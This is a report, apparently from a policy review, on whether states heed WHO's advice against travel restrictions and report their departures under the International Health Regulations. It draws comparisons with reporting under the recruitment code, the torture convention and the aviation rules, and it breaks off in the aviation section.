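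Public opinion often favours restrictions. In October 2014 about 70% of Americans wanted tighter border measures against Ebola, according to a poll that Worsnop cites. But Grépin and colleagues describe an American study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which people became less supportive of travel restrictions once they understood WHO's position. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025), in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, argue that such advice often never reaches the public, and that opposition parties can pass it on or play it down as suits them. If so, WHO's advice might influence voters even when it doesn't influence ministers, provided that some politician gains by publicising it.

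### Did declaring an emergency prompt restrictions?

WHO warns governments of a serious outbreak and, at about the same time, advises them not to restrict travel. The warning may weaken the effect of the advice. Guinea reported its first Ebola cases in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August, which gave Worsnop a chance to separate the effect of the declaration from the effect of the outbreak. Only Gambia and Bahrain imposed travel barriers before the declaration. Another 42 states did so afterwards, the first of them the next day, and nearly half of all 44 had imposed barriers within two weeks of the declaration.

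The link between the declaration and new barriers remained after Worsnop controlled for case numbers, deaths and newspaper coverage. The severity of the outbreak did not predict when states would impose barriers, and no more states imposed them after about 90 days from the declaration, even though the outbreak was still growing. Worsnop also considered whether alarm among rich states in early August had caused both the declaration and the barriers, but rich states were no more likely than others to impose barriers in those two weeks.

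Other events also prompted restrictions. A second wave began in mid-October, just after the first known transmission of Ebola inside the United States. WHO makes a declaration when its experts are worried, so governments that react to the same news will seem to be reacting to WHO. Worsnop controlled for the most obvious signs of this, but she had no records of what governments discussed and acknowledges that her analysis does not identify the mechanism.

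During COVID-19, most states acted before the declaration. An even larger wave of restrictions followed in March 2020, around the time WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, but case numbers and media coverage were also rising quickly. Grépin and colleagues therefore decline to infer a cause from their own data, though they cite a 2022 study by Worsnop and others that still found an association after allowing for both. In 2026 the United States announced its ban one day after the declaration, and Jordan and Bahrain followed a day later. But Uganda had confirmed its first two cases only on 15 and 16 May, so the governments may have been responding to the spread of the disease.

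If emergency declarations prompt states to impose restrictions, comparing states' conduct before and after WHO declares an emergency and issues advice will make the advice look less effective than it is. The advice may have restrained some governments while the declaration alarmed others.

### Were the other states influenced?

In 2015, 69% of states had no substantial restrictions, so WHO's advice could have kept at most 69% from imposing them. The figure could be much lower, because many states may never have considered a restriction. In Worsnop's model, even a state like El Salvador in 2009, which was in the group most inclined to impose barriers, had a 62% chance of not doing so, but we can't tell from the model how much of that is due to WHO.

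Individual cases give mixed evidence that WHO's advice influenced states. In 2009 Colombia considered banning pork imports but decided against it, citing objections from its own pork industry rather than WHO's advice. The data still record it as having followed the advice. France welcomed WHO's Ebola recommendations on the day they came out and undertook to meet all of them. That is better evidence of influence, but France may not have wanted a ban anyway. The United States had a reason to depart from the advice in 2014, since public opinion and many members of Congress favored an entry ban. It did not impose one, but its own health experts could have persuaded it without WHO's help.

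It is also hard to tell whether WHO's advice explains the near absence of entry bans in Europe. European governments discuss health threats with each other, and in May 2026 the European Union's Health Security Committee told its members that they did not need to screen passengers arriving from the DRC and Uganda. When regional and global advice agree, a government's adherence doesn't show which it followed.

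Canada provides the clearest sign that the regulations restrained a government. Early in 2020 its chief public health officer said that Canada had signed the IHR and "we'll be called to account if we do anything different", according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. The federal government gave this as a reason for its reluctance to close the border, while some provincial premiers accused it of helping the virus to spread. An official's public explanation may not be the whole reason for a policy, and Canada was less cautious in 2014, when it banned entry over Ebola. But the comment at least shows a government treating the need to answer for a departure from the advice as a reason not to depart from it.

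Oman restricted travel even though its government had heard WHO's advice. On 3 February 2020, Seif Al-Abri, the health ministry's director general of disease surveillance, told a government committee that WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after he left the meeting, he learned that the government was suspending flights to and from China (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020, *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*).

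During the COVID-19 pandemic, almost every government felt threatened and departed from WHO's advice. This suggests that adherence was high in 2009 and 2014 in good part because most states had little to gain from restrictions, as Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties would predict. The advice may still have delayed some departures or made them milder, as it possibly did in Canada.

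### Was the advice right?

WHO opposes border restrictions partly because a government that expects to lose trade and visitors when it reports an outbreak may conceal the next one. Closures can also push travellers onto unmonitored routes and slow the delivery of staff and supplies. In May 2026 the Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries' entry rules applied to crew who had recently been there.

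Some departures from WHO's advice were mistakes even by their own logic. In 2015 Afghanistan required visa applicants to submit a doctor's certificate saying they did not have Ebola. Rhymer and Speare point out that a test may miss the infection until the third day of symptoms, and that symptoms can take 21 days to appear. A doctor could therefore honestly certify a traveller who then fell ill three weeks later.

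COVID-19 made the blanket advice harder to defend. Early in the pandemic, many experts believed that travel restrictions didn't work, and some lawyers argued that they broke international law. *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission*, which used governments' actual closures instead of a randomised trial, found that the total closures in place by 19 March 2020 temporarily slowed transmission. The targeted closures in place by 5 February, most of which would have been aimed at China, were not enough to slow the pandemic worldwide. The benefit of closing borders depended on how governments used the extra time, and they had to weigh it against heavy economic and social harm.

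Other evidence is mixed. Grépin and colleagues conclude that quarantine combined with testing may be worthwhile if governments introduce it early and apply it to nearly everyone, but that temperature checks and similar screening find few infected travellers. *Importation models for travel-related SARS-CoV-2 cases reported in Newfoundland and Labrador* describes the evidence behind travel policy as low-quality, which may help to explain why governments' choices varied so much. By July 2021 WHO was recommending measures proportionate to the risk and adapted to each country's circumstances. WHO thus came closer to accepting what some governments had done against its advice in early 2020, although this doesn't mean every closure was justified.

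States also had trouble telling what WHO wanted. *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023), by Worsnop and three co-authors, compares the guidance in all seven emergencies WHO had declared by then and finds it unclear, inconsistent and hard to relate to states' legal obligations. In February 2020, for example, WHO changed its wording to accept that travel restrictions might be justified early in an outbreak to gain time, such as in places with few international connections, though it still advised against them in general. A remote island state that closed its airport the following week might have been following the advice, but a tally of travel measures would count its closure with those of states that had ignored the advice.

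## Did states report their departures, and did reporting change anything?

During the West African Ebola outbreak, few states told WHO when they went beyond its travel advice. WHO found most departures by looking for them, and most of the states it wrote to did not reply. The outbreak left the most detailed record of any emergency of how states treated the duty to explain, but the record can't show how many governments the duty restrained, because a government that drops a plan to close its border has nothing to report.

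### Ebola in West Africa

In 2015 WHO's member states asked for a review of how the IHR had worked during the outbreak. The Review Committee, a panel of outside experts, gave its findings in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016). It wrote that "very few" countries inform WHO of measures that go beyond its advice, and that few justify or reconsider them even when WHO asks. It called this an "unacceptable disregard for their obligations". The committee gave no figure for "very few", so its findings don't show what share of departing states reported without a reminder.

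By 1 April 2015, WHO's own search had collected 570 reports or rumours of travel measures, involving 69 countries. WHO set aside more than 470 of them because the measures, such as temperature checks and questionnaires, did not interfere with travel. It followed up the other 100 and concluded that 41 seemed to interfere, through compulsory quarantine, refused visas, cancelled flights or closed borders. About one in 14 of the original reports and rumours therefore concerned a measure that a state might have had to explain. If states had reported those measures on time, WHO could have gone straight to them.

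WHO then asked governments to verify the measures it considered excessive, and 40% of the states responded. The Review Committee does not say how many states WHO asked. If WHO wrote about all 41 measures, and each belonged to a different state, about 16 states replied. A government could also reply by confirming that a measure existed, without giving any science to support it.

The Review Committee gives no figure for how late the reports were. A state that responded only after WHO wrote to it had probably already missed the 48-hour deadline, because WHO first had to hear about the measure and assess it.

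It is also unclear how many states withdrew a measure because WHO objected. On 18 December 2015, 16 months after the declaration, 34 countries still had measures that WHO considered disproportionate. The regulations require a state to review such a measure within three months. Most of the measures that interfered with travel dated from October 2014, so governments should have reviewed them by January 2015. Some may have done so and kept them, which the regulations permit if the measures still meet the conditions.

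The figure of 34 is lower than the 44 states with barriers that Worsnop counted up to January 2015, but this doesn't show that WHO succeeded in getting states to lift them. The two lists use different definitions. The outbreak was also nearly over by December 2015, so governments had less reason to keep their restrictions, whether or not WHO had written to them.

### Influenza, COVID-19 and Ebola in 2026

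Worsnop's data on the 2009 influenza pandemic can't show what share of departing states sent WHO a rationale, because a state could appear in her count whether or not it had sent one. The large dataset on COVID-19 travel measures has the same limitation.

Another Review Committee found in 2021 that WHO had not challenged any state that reported a COVID-19 measure, although Article 43 allows WHO to ask a state to reconsider. WHO may have accepted the states' reasons, or it may have had too few staff to examine them while nearly every government was restricting travel. Either way, objections from WHO can't explain why any of these states later lifted its restrictions.

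A duty to explain should lead to a report, then scrutiny of the reasons, then a government decision to keep or change the measure. Most governments didn't answer WHO's questions during the West African outbreak, and no one challenged the governments that reported during the first year of COVID-19. Neither emergency therefore provides much evidence about what states do when someone finds their reasons inadequate.

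The 2026 Ebola outbreak could still provide some evidence, since the Director-General kept the emergency in force on 18 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). But it is hard to tell from public sources which governments have filed reports of their departures. For example, the list of travel bans in Arab News' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) includes only what governments announced.

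Public appeals had little visible effect on the United States and Canada, the two governments whose measures are easiest to follow. According to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), Tedros said in Kampala on 8 June that states restricting travel from Uganda needed to reconsider, because Uganda was reporting its cases openly. The next day the United States urged European governments to adopt restrictions like its own, and a European Commission spokesperson replied that there was no evidence that more border measures were needed. On 13 July the United States went further and stopped its citizens from flying home from the DRC on commercial flights until they had spent at least 21 days in a third country. Canada also tightened its rules in July.

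Canada's May suspension ran for 90 days, so it came up for renewal almost exactly when the regulations require a review. Canada extended its measures. A government can therefore meet the review requirement and still leave a measure in place, and outsiders can't tell how seriously it considered ending the measure unless it publishes its reasoning.

### Measures that were "not health-related"

When WHO asked governments for a rationale in 2014–15, some replied that they did not owe one because their measures were not "health-related" and so did not fall under the IHR. These governments had often suspended flights or visas but had rarely imposed quarantine, which is plainly a health measure.

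The regulations define a health measure as a procedure applied to prevent the spread of disease or contamination, and they exclude law enforcement and security measures. The definition depends on a measure's purpose, whichever ministry carries it out. A government that stops issuing visas because of Ebola is trying to keep the disease out, so its reply to WHO looks weak. But WHO has to rely largely on the government's own account of its purpose, and a government can describe a visa suspension as ordinary immigration control. The Review Committee said only that the matter needed clarification. Canada and the United States would have had trouble describing their measures as immigration control in 2026, because their public health agencies had defended them on health grounds.

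Other parts of Article 43 vary in precision. A state must report a measure that significantly interferes with international traffic, which generally means refusing people or goods entry or departure, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. An entry ban clearly qualifies. A measure must also be no more restrictive than "reasonably available alternatives", and this condition is harder to apply. A rich state may be able to test travellers and trace their contacts, while a state with few laboratories may have no real alternative to closing an airport. The same ban could therefore break the rule in one state but not in the other.

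Not all restrictions came from national governments. Most of the additional measures that affected ships in 2014–15 came from decisions about particular ports or vessels, and nine airlines temporarily stopped flying to affected countries. A health ministry might not know what one of its ports had decided, and an airline has no duty to report to WHO.

### Health officials who need permission

Each state has a national focal point, the office that exchanges information with WHO under the regulations. At WHO's request, Wilson, Halabi and colleagues studied how well these offices could do their job, using 25 interviews and 105 completed surveys (*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations*, 2021). Many focal points said they needed approval from authorities outside the health sector before notifying WHO of an outbreak. Officials in other ministries, many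 of whom did not know the regulations well, checked the documents and considered how the notification might harm the country.

The study covers reports of disease outbreaks, so it is only indirect evidence about reports of border measures. Still, the problem is probably worse for border measures. A health official reporting an outbreak has to persuade other ministries to release bad news, while one reporting a flight ban may have to ask the ministries that imposed it for a scientific rationale they never had. Oman's health officials could have faced this problem in 2020, when their government suspended flights to China despite WHO's advice.

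Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that states were breaking the regulations on purpose. This supports the managerial view that states fall short mainly because of confusion and weak capacity. Some focal points were unsure how to report an event, some offices could be reached only at certain hours, and half of the 105 states had no plan for training their staff.

But the method was unlikely to uncover deliberate breaches. WHO had requested the study, and one of its co-authors worked in WHO's IHR secretariat, so officials had some reason not to admit them. According to *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer and colleagues, 2021), the survey was voluntary and 121 of the 196 states answered at least part of it. The other 75 may have included some of the least cooperative. Officials at a focal point can also want to report but be overruled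 by ministers, in which case the state is deliberately breaking the rules even though the officials are not.

Training would help officials who don't know how to file a report, but not those whose foreign ministry refuses to approve it. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) reports that an average of 99% of focal points could be reached by email in yearly exercises in WHO's Western Pacific region between 2008 and 2024. At least in that region, most failures to reply can't be due to lost messages. Recent amendments to the IHR require each state to name a national authority to coordinate how it implements the regulations. This could bring health officials closer to decisions about borders, provided that governments give the new authority some power over other ministries.

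### Few readers and no penalty

During most of the West African outbreak, other governments could not read the explanations that states did send. Article 43 requires WHO to share these with other states, whether or not the sender agrees. But according to the 2016 report, WHO had only "recently begun" to do so, after an earlier review committee recommended it. WHO shared them through the Event Information Site, a secure website for national focal points that journalists, opposition parties and stranded travellers can't use.

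Only officials of other governments read the reports on the secure site, which makes it hard for reporting to work through reputation or pressure at home. Some of those governments may have similar restrictions and little wish to criticise anyone else's.

States that did not report their departures also faced few consequences. The Review Committee considered sanctions but thought they would be "inappropriate and of little value". The regulations have a procedure for settling disputes between states, but no state had ever used it, probably because both sides have to agree to take part. A state that ignored WHO's letter could expect another letter or a general appeal to all governments.

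The Review Committee had more hope for openness. It suggested that WHO's secretariat could assess each state's compliance and publish the results, or at least share them with other governments. It also proposed linking WHO's advice to trade law. A government can bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) without the other side's consent, and a state that loses and still does not comply can face trade sanctions. If WHO issued longer-term recommendations, the WTO might treat them as standards when judging a restriction. The committee's example was an outbreak of foodborne disease, so the idea fits the pork bans of 2009 better than a refusal to admit travellers.

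WHO has been cautious about publishing what governments tell it, in part because health ministries may say less if they expect their words to appear in the press. But the Review Committee heard evidence that airlines and other companies might have avoided some harmful decisions if WHO had given them more information.

### Did the duty inform WHO or restrain states?

WHO received some information about departures under the duty to explain in 2014–15, though much less than the regulations required. It is unclear how much of this information resulted from the duty, because some health ministries would probably have answered a request from WHO anyway, and WHO could have searched news reports and government websites itself. Article 43's clearest contribution was to entitle WHO to ask for reasons and to set conditions for judging them.

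Departures may also make it harder for WHO to learn about outbreaks, a concern that Tedros repeated on 17 November 2026, according to ABC Color's *El comité de emergencia de la OMS se reúne* (2026). An earlier panel on the West African Ebola outbreak had reached a similar conclusion. States plausibly have an incentive to delay reporting an outbreak if they expect others to depart from WHO's advice, but this doesn't explain much of the initial delay in West Africa. The first known case occurred in Guinea in December 2013, and local health workers at first suspected cholera. A laboratory confirmed Ebola on 22 March 2014, and Guinea's authorities alerted WHO the same day. The virus had spread for three months mainly because nobody had recognized it.

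The filing rate is weak evidence of whether a duty to report restrains states. Suppose ten governments want to close their borders, and four of them take the duty to explain seriously. Those four drop their plans because they can't produce a scientific rationale, while the other six close their borders and tell WHO nothing. WHO then sees six closures and no filings, which looks like complete failure, although the duty has prevented four of the ten closures. If all ten instead closed their borders and each sent WHO a page of stock phrases, the filing rate would be 100% even though the duty had prevented no closures.

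The governments most likely to report a departure may also be the ones most likely to be deterred from departing, and those that are deterred never appear among the departures. This makes the duty look weaker than it is. There may not be many such governments, though. The best evidence for one is Canada in early 2020, when its chief public health officer cited the prospect of having to account for a departure. Canada later closed its border anyway, as most governments did, so the duty may have delayed the closure but did not prevent it.

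Comparing the states WHO wrote to with those it did not would not show whether the letters changed anything either. WHO wrote about the measures that seemed most excessive, and the governments behind them may have been the least willing to change course. If their restrictions lasted longer than others', that would not mean the letters had backfired. Comparing states that replied with states that did not has the opposite problem, because a government that answers WHO may already be more inclined to listen to it.

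The evidence is fairly clear only for the governments that departed from WHO's advice and did not explain why. Neither the advice nor the duty to report was enough to stop them. Some may have chosen a milder measure than they first intended, but a government that did not expect to report to WHO had little reason to choose a measure it could justify in a report.

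## Does regular reporting improve conduct? Evidence from health and human rights

Regular reporting has probably reduced torture in some participating states, according to the best research on human rights treaties. The evidence from health is weaker. WHO has collected reports on the recruitment of foreign health workers since 2012, but policy changes are hard to attribute to them. Governments also grade their own readiness for epidemics every year, and outsiders who examined some of the same countries gave lower grades. States report at fixed intervals under all three arrangements, but they must explain travel measures only when they go beyond WHO's advice.

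### Recruiting nurses and doctors abroad

Rich countries fill many hospital jobs with people who trained in poorer countries, some of which already have too few health workers. In 2010 WHO's member states adopted the Global Code of Practice on the International Recruitment of Health Personnel. It discourages governments from actively recruiting in developing countries with critical shortages, and asks countries that gain staff to support health systems in the countries that lose them. International law does not require governments to follow the Code or to submit the reports that WHO requests every three years.

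The number of states that report has risen slowly, according to WHO's *Health and care workforce* (2025):

| Round | States that reported | Share of WHO's 194 members |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 56 | 29% |
| 2015–16 | 74 | 38% |
| 2018–19 | 80 | 41% |
| 2021–22 | 80 | 41% |
| 2024–25, by 30 September 2024 | 86 | 44% |
| 2024–25, by 5 December 2024 | 90 | 46% |

The group of reporting states changed a lot between rounds. Of the 80 states that reported in 2021–22, 28 had not done so again by September 2024, while 34 others had reported. Only 52 states had reported both times, so WHO could follow changes between the two rounds in about a quarter of its members. Countries that recruit staff from abroad were also more likely to report than those that lose them. WHO had received reports from eight of the ten main destination countries, but from only 16 of the 55 countries it lists as having the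 most serious shortages.

More states report under binding instruments. WHO compares the Code with the IHR, where reporting had reached 99% of states 18 years after adoption, and with its tobacco treaty, where it had reached 74%. It attributes the difference to compulsory reporting and to dedicated money and staff. But compulsion wasn't enough by itself, since most states missed at least one annual IHR report between 2010 and 2016, when the legal duty was the same as later.

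The contents of the reports are harder to interpret. In the fifth round, 57 of the 86 states that reported (66%) said they had taken steps to implement at least one of a group of the Code's recommendations. This was easy to meet, since publicising the Code among interested groups was enough. Based on the reports alone, the share of all members that had taken such a step could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 108 states that did not report had done so, to 85%, if all of them had.

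Two surveys asked people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States whether the Code had changed anything. Edge and Hoffman (2013), in *Empirical impact evaluation of the WHO Global Code of Practice*, wrote to 334 people who worked on recruitment or the rules for it. Of the 42 who replied, 86% said the Code had not meaningfully affected their country's practices, policies or regulations, and 60% thought their colleagues had not heard of it. Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016), in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, repeated the survey in 2014 with 44 respondents and again found no significant policy change resulting directly from the Code. Eighteen of the 44 were largely unaware of it, though some of them worked in workforce planning or licensed foreign doctors.

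Neither survey is a good test of whether reporting improves conduct. The first ended in March 2011, a year before WHO collected its first reports, and the second took place after only one round. About one in eight people replied to the first and one in nine to the second. The surveys suggest that the Code was slow to reach the people who recruit. A Canadian respondent told Tam and colleagues that "those who are reporting are not those recruiting". A health ministry may write the report while hospitals and private agencies hire the nurses.

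Some governments have since adopted the advice as policy. Germany has a law against active recruitment from the countries on WHO's shortage list, and Norway states in its plan for 2024–27 that it will not recruit from countries that need the workers themselves. Germany's reliance on WHO's list is good evidence that the guidance influenced its government, but it isn't evidence that reporting did, because Germany could have passed the same law without ever sending WHO a report.

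Britain is a harder case because it had its own code from 2001, nine years before WHO's. An agency that breaks the British code can lose the right to supply staff to the National Health Service, the country's largest employer. Foreign-trained doctors fell from 74.7% of new doctors in 2003 to 45.2% in 2007. Tam and colleagues warn that the code may not have been the main cause. If it did contribute, the threat of lost business is a more likely reason than any report to an international body.

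Migration has continued to grow. In several rich countries the number of foreign-trained doctors and nurses rose substantially around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, by as much as 57%. The Code accepts that health workers have a right to move, so this growth isn't necessarily a departure from it. The Code's central term is also easy to avoid. A government can truthfully report that it does not "actively recruit" from the listed countries while simplifying its visa and licensing rules so that nurses from those countries apply directly. WHO's expert advisory group found that such indirect policies now predominate.

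The group's final report, in 2026, noted progress on data, migrants' rights and ethical recruitment in national policies, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026). But it found that the investments in source countries' health systems "have not materialised", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* (2026). Destination countries appear to have adopted the parts of the Code that cost them little and neglected the part that would require substantial spending. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern from a commitment without enforcement.

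The Code has also influenced some governments in a way WHO did not intend. Many have misread it as a ban on all recruitment from the listed countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Amendments to the Code Regulating Health Worker Mobility Were Adopted* (2026). The Code allows recruitment under agreements that help the source country. The Center, a think tank that promotes such agreements, says some trained nurses in Ghana are underemployed at home and effectively unable to take jobs abroad. Five rounds of reporting had not cleared up the misreading.

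Several countries asked for enforcement clauses in 2025, as Health Policy Watch's *Countries Call for Enforcement of Code on International Recruitment of Health Workers* reported. In May 2026 the member states kept the Code voluntary but extended it to care workers, confirmed that it applies in emergencies and encouraged more investment in source countries.

### Governments that grade themselves

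The IHR also require states to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks. Every state must assess its own progress each year, while external evaluation is voluntary, according to Razavi, Collins and colleagues in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*. The self-assessment now has 35 indicators across 15 technical areas, including laboratories and disease surveillance.

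WHO introduced the external evaluations in 2016, after reviews of the West African Ebola outbreak concluded that self-assessments were not always accurate. National officials and foreign experts examine a country together and grade its capacities from 1 to 5. The evaluations cover similar ground to the self-assessments, so researchers can compare the scores. Tsai and Katz, in *Measuring Global Health Security*, compared 32 countries that had both scores for the same year and found that the external scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower.

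The obvious explanation is that governments overrate themselves. The gap could also arise because the two forms asked different questions, or because a health ministry that hopes to attract donors has a reason to show evaluators its weaknesses. The 32 governments had volunteered for evaluation. Those that refused may have had more to hide, in which case the average gap for all states would be larger.

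Still, by 2016, after two extensions of the deadline, only about a third of states said they had built the capacities that the regulations require. Governments thus seem to have been fairly willing to admit that they had missed a binding standard, but to have overstated how close they had come. Their reports are more credible when they admit failure than when they claim success, because governments have less reason to invent a failure.

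The gap may have narrowed since then. *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2021) compared the 2017 and 2018 self-assessments with external evaluations, after earlier signs that bias had fallen somewhat. WHO introduced a new self-assessment form in 2018, so it is hard to tell whether any improvement came from clearer questions or from governments grading themselves more honestly because they expected foreign experts to visit.

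The scores were also a poor guide to what happened in a real emergency. *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19* (2025) examines 80 countries. Of the 32 high-income countries, 26 had high self-assessment scores, compared with 4 of the 21 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. The scores may therefore reflect a country's wealth as much as its readiness. But their poor prediction doesn't prove that countries reported dishonestly, since a country can have excellent laboratories and a government that ignores what they find.

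An international body that relies on self-reports would do better to ask for facts that someone else can check. A government has less room to be optimistic when asked how many of its laboratories can test for a virus than when asked to rate its laboratories from 1 to 5. But even accurate scores wouldn't show whether yearly reporting led governments to build anything. A ministry might open a laboratory because a low score embarrassed it, or because a donor had already agreed to pay for one.

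### Torture and women's rights

Human rights treaties allow a better test because many states have reported under them for decades, and researchers can measure those states' conduct from sources other than their own reports. But these treaties are binding. A state that tortures prisoners breaks the Convention Against Torture whether or not it sends a report. Research on the convention can therefore show what reporting adds to a legal rule, but not what it would add to optional advice.

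Early results were discouraging. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared treaty membership with conduct in 166 countries over about four decades, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. States that had ratified a treaty often behaved no better than otherwise similar states that had not, and sometimes worse. Hathaway suggested that governments win approval by joining a treaty and then face little pressure to honour it, so joining can substitute for reform.

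But states that join a treaty don't always take part in its reporting process. A party to the Convention Against Torture must report within a year of joining and every four years after that, but some parties report years late. A study that records only whether a state has ratified groups a government that has answered questions in Geneva five times with one that has never submitted a report.

Creamer and Simmons studied the reporting itself, using original data on the reports that states submitted to the Committee Against Torture, the independent experts who monitor the convention. They examined how the reporting process related to the pervasiveness of torture and inhumane treatment, and conclude that it did influence these abuses. They describe their work as the first systematic study of how self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights outcomes, so the finding is important but not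 yet supported by many similar studies.

The committee can criticise a government but can't punish it. When states were drafting the convention in the early 1980s, some wanted a committee with extensive powers because, in the words of the record that Creamer and Simmons quote, "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful". Other states resisted. If the committee nevertheless reduces torture, the pressure on governments probably comes from someone else. Creamer and Simmons look for that pressure among campaign groups, journalists and legislators in each country.

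Suppose a government reports that every detainee sees a doctor within a day. A local legal-aid group tells the committee in its own account, known as a shadow report, that the doctor visits one prison only on Tuesdays. The committee questions the government's delegation about this in public. A newspaper at home prints the exchange, and an opposition politician uses it to propose a law on medical examinations. This can happen even if the government's report is dishonest, as long as the government makes a claim that somebody can contradict.

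Creamer and Simmons support this account with evidence of shadow reports, media attention and legislative activity on torture. This evidence makes the domestic route more believable, but it doesn't establish that the route caused the improvement. Newspapers may cover a review and parliament may debate a bill while the police carry on as before. Torture could also fall for a reason unrelated to the review, such as the end of an insurgency.

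Their later article covers several treaties, especially the one on discrimination against women. It documents other ways reporting could help, besides pressure from domestic groups. Officials who have to compile figures may discover a problem nobody had measured, and those who defend the figures before experts may come to share some of the experts' views. Courts and legislatures can also draw on the committees' conclusions when they develop national law. Creamer and Simmons say these mechanisms could plausibly explain the association between reporting and better practice. Some could work without much public attention, which matters for technical subjects that newspapers rarely cover.

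Hathaway's results and those of Creamer and Simmons can both be right, because ratification may do little on its own while repeated review helps the states that go through it. The studies also share a measurement problem. Researchers usually score torture from the yearly accounts of bodies such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. If a treaty leads a government to open its prisons to visitors, those accounts may record more abuse even as abuse falls. This would make treaties look less effective than they are and could explain part of what Hathaway found.

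### Would the same states have improved anyway?

Governments that intend to reform may be more willing to report. If so, states that report will improve more often than states that don't, even if the reports achieve nothing. This is selection bias, because the two groups differed before any state reported.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 50 have governments that want to reduce torture. Of these reformers, 40 report, while only 10 of the other 50 states do. Reporting has no effect in this example, and 60% of reformers and 20% of the others improve whether they report or not.

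| Government | States that reported and improved | States that stayed silent and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Wants reform | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Does not want reform | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All | 26 of 50 (52%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would credit reporting with an improvement of 24 percentage points. Comparing governments within either of the other rows would show that the true effect is zero. But researchers can't make that comparison, because they can't observe which governments sincerely want reform. They can control for factors correlated with that desire, such as democracy, income and civil war, and hope that the remaining bias is small.

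Comparing a state with its own past accounts for traits that don't change, such as its legal tradition. It can't isolate the effect of reporting if a new government takes office, sends the overdue reports and retrains the police in the same year. A better comparison would use delays that the government didn't choose. If two states file at the same time and a backlog makes one wait two years longer for its review, the delay has little to do with either government's intentions. If torture then fell earlier in the state reviewed first, reporting would be a more convincing explanation.

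The bias can also hide a benefit of reporting. Campaigners and foreign governments may press hardest for reports from states with the worst records, and those states would then report more and still look bad. Studies of ratification have the same problem, since a government may join a treaty because it is under criticism for torture. Hathaway's negative results therefore need as much caution as the positive results of later work.

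The problem is worse in the health cases, because the same document is often the evidence for both reporting and conduct. A state that sends WHO no recruitment report also provides no account of its policy, and if a state refuses external evaluation, the only scores available are the ones it gave itself. Studies of torture at least have information about states that don't report.

### When reporting is more likely to help

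Repeated reporting lets reviewers hold a government to what it said last time. A minister's promise of a new law is harder to abandon if the same committee asks about it four years later. The recruitment code loses much of this advantage when a third of the states that report in one round don't report in the next. Frequent reporting isn't enough, however, since most states missed the deadline for building their health capacities even though they had to report on them every year.

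Outside review matters most where a government has a reason to exaggerate and nobody else has the facts. The external health evaluations found errors that another ten years of self-assessment might have missed. For the recruitment code, Tam and colleagues found no mechanism to verify states' answers or even to check that states had understood the questions. Local groups can partly make up for this, but only 13 independent organisations sent WHO a report in the latest round, and most were from high-income countries.

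Publishing the results of reporting lets people outside the process use them. When Tam and colleagues asked how to strengthen the Code, nine of the 11 respondents who suggested changes wanted regular public reports on how well each country followed it. One Australian thought that rich countries had too much "pride" to risk being exposed as exploiters. This is an opinion, not a measured effect, but it fits the domestic route that Creamer and Simmons describe.

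The torture convention combines repeated reports, outside review, publicity and local campaigning, so its record doesn't show how much each contributes. Campaigners also need some freedom to act. Newspapers can't use the committee's criticism to put pressure on anyone if they can't print it, and a parliament that the government controls won't pass a law the government opposes.

The recruitment code has a further difficulty, even in open democracies. Torture usually harms people inside the country that reports on it, where they have relatives, lawyers and sometimes votes. When a rich country recruits a nurse from Malawi, patients in Malawi lose her care, while voters in the rich country get a better-staffed hospital. A report to WHO gives those voters little reason to complain. Reports on AI deployment would face the same difficulty if a system brought profits and jobs to the host state while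 most of the people it harmed lived elsewhere.

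## Do duties to report departures work better in aviation and finance?

Nearly every state has filed something under the international aviation rules, and European bank supervisors must report whether they follow each guideline. Both systems therefore get more information from governments than WHO did during the West African Ebola outbreak, when it had to search for departures itself. But there is little evidence that filing alone changes what states do. The clearest signs of change come from the rules on money laundering, where foreign experts examine a country, publish their findings, and may put the country on a list that makes banks warier of it.

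### Aviation: what states must report

The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, which issues both standards and recommended practices. Under Article 38, a state that can't comply with a standard must notify ICAO how its own rules differ, and ICAO must tell the other states. ICAO only urges states to report differences from its recommended practices, according to its *Electronic Filing of Differences (EFOD) by States* (2013).

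*Implementation of Annex 9*, a presentation by an ICAO official (Thaker, 2018), describes standards as having "conditional binding force". A state can keep a rule that differs from a standard if it notifies the difference, but it breaks the convention if it departs without notifying anybody. Recommended practices are closer in status to WHO's travel advice, and the aviation system does not require states to explain departures from them.

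ICAO asks states to report any differences from a new standard before it applies. ICAO (2025), a set of training slides, gives the example of an amendment to the aerodrome standards that ICAO's Council adopted on 7 March 2022. States had until 18 July to object and had to report differences before 3 October, a month before the amendment applied. Other governments could therefore know about a difference before it affected their airlines. WHO, by contrast, may not hear of a border closure until two days after it starts, even if the state reports on time.

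ICAO also asks states to confirm that they comply. Its letter *Adoption of Amendment 44 to Annex 15* (2025), for example, set a deadline of 27 October 2025 for reporting both differences and compliance. If every state that follows a standard confirmed this, ICAO could tell those states from the ones that ignored the letter.

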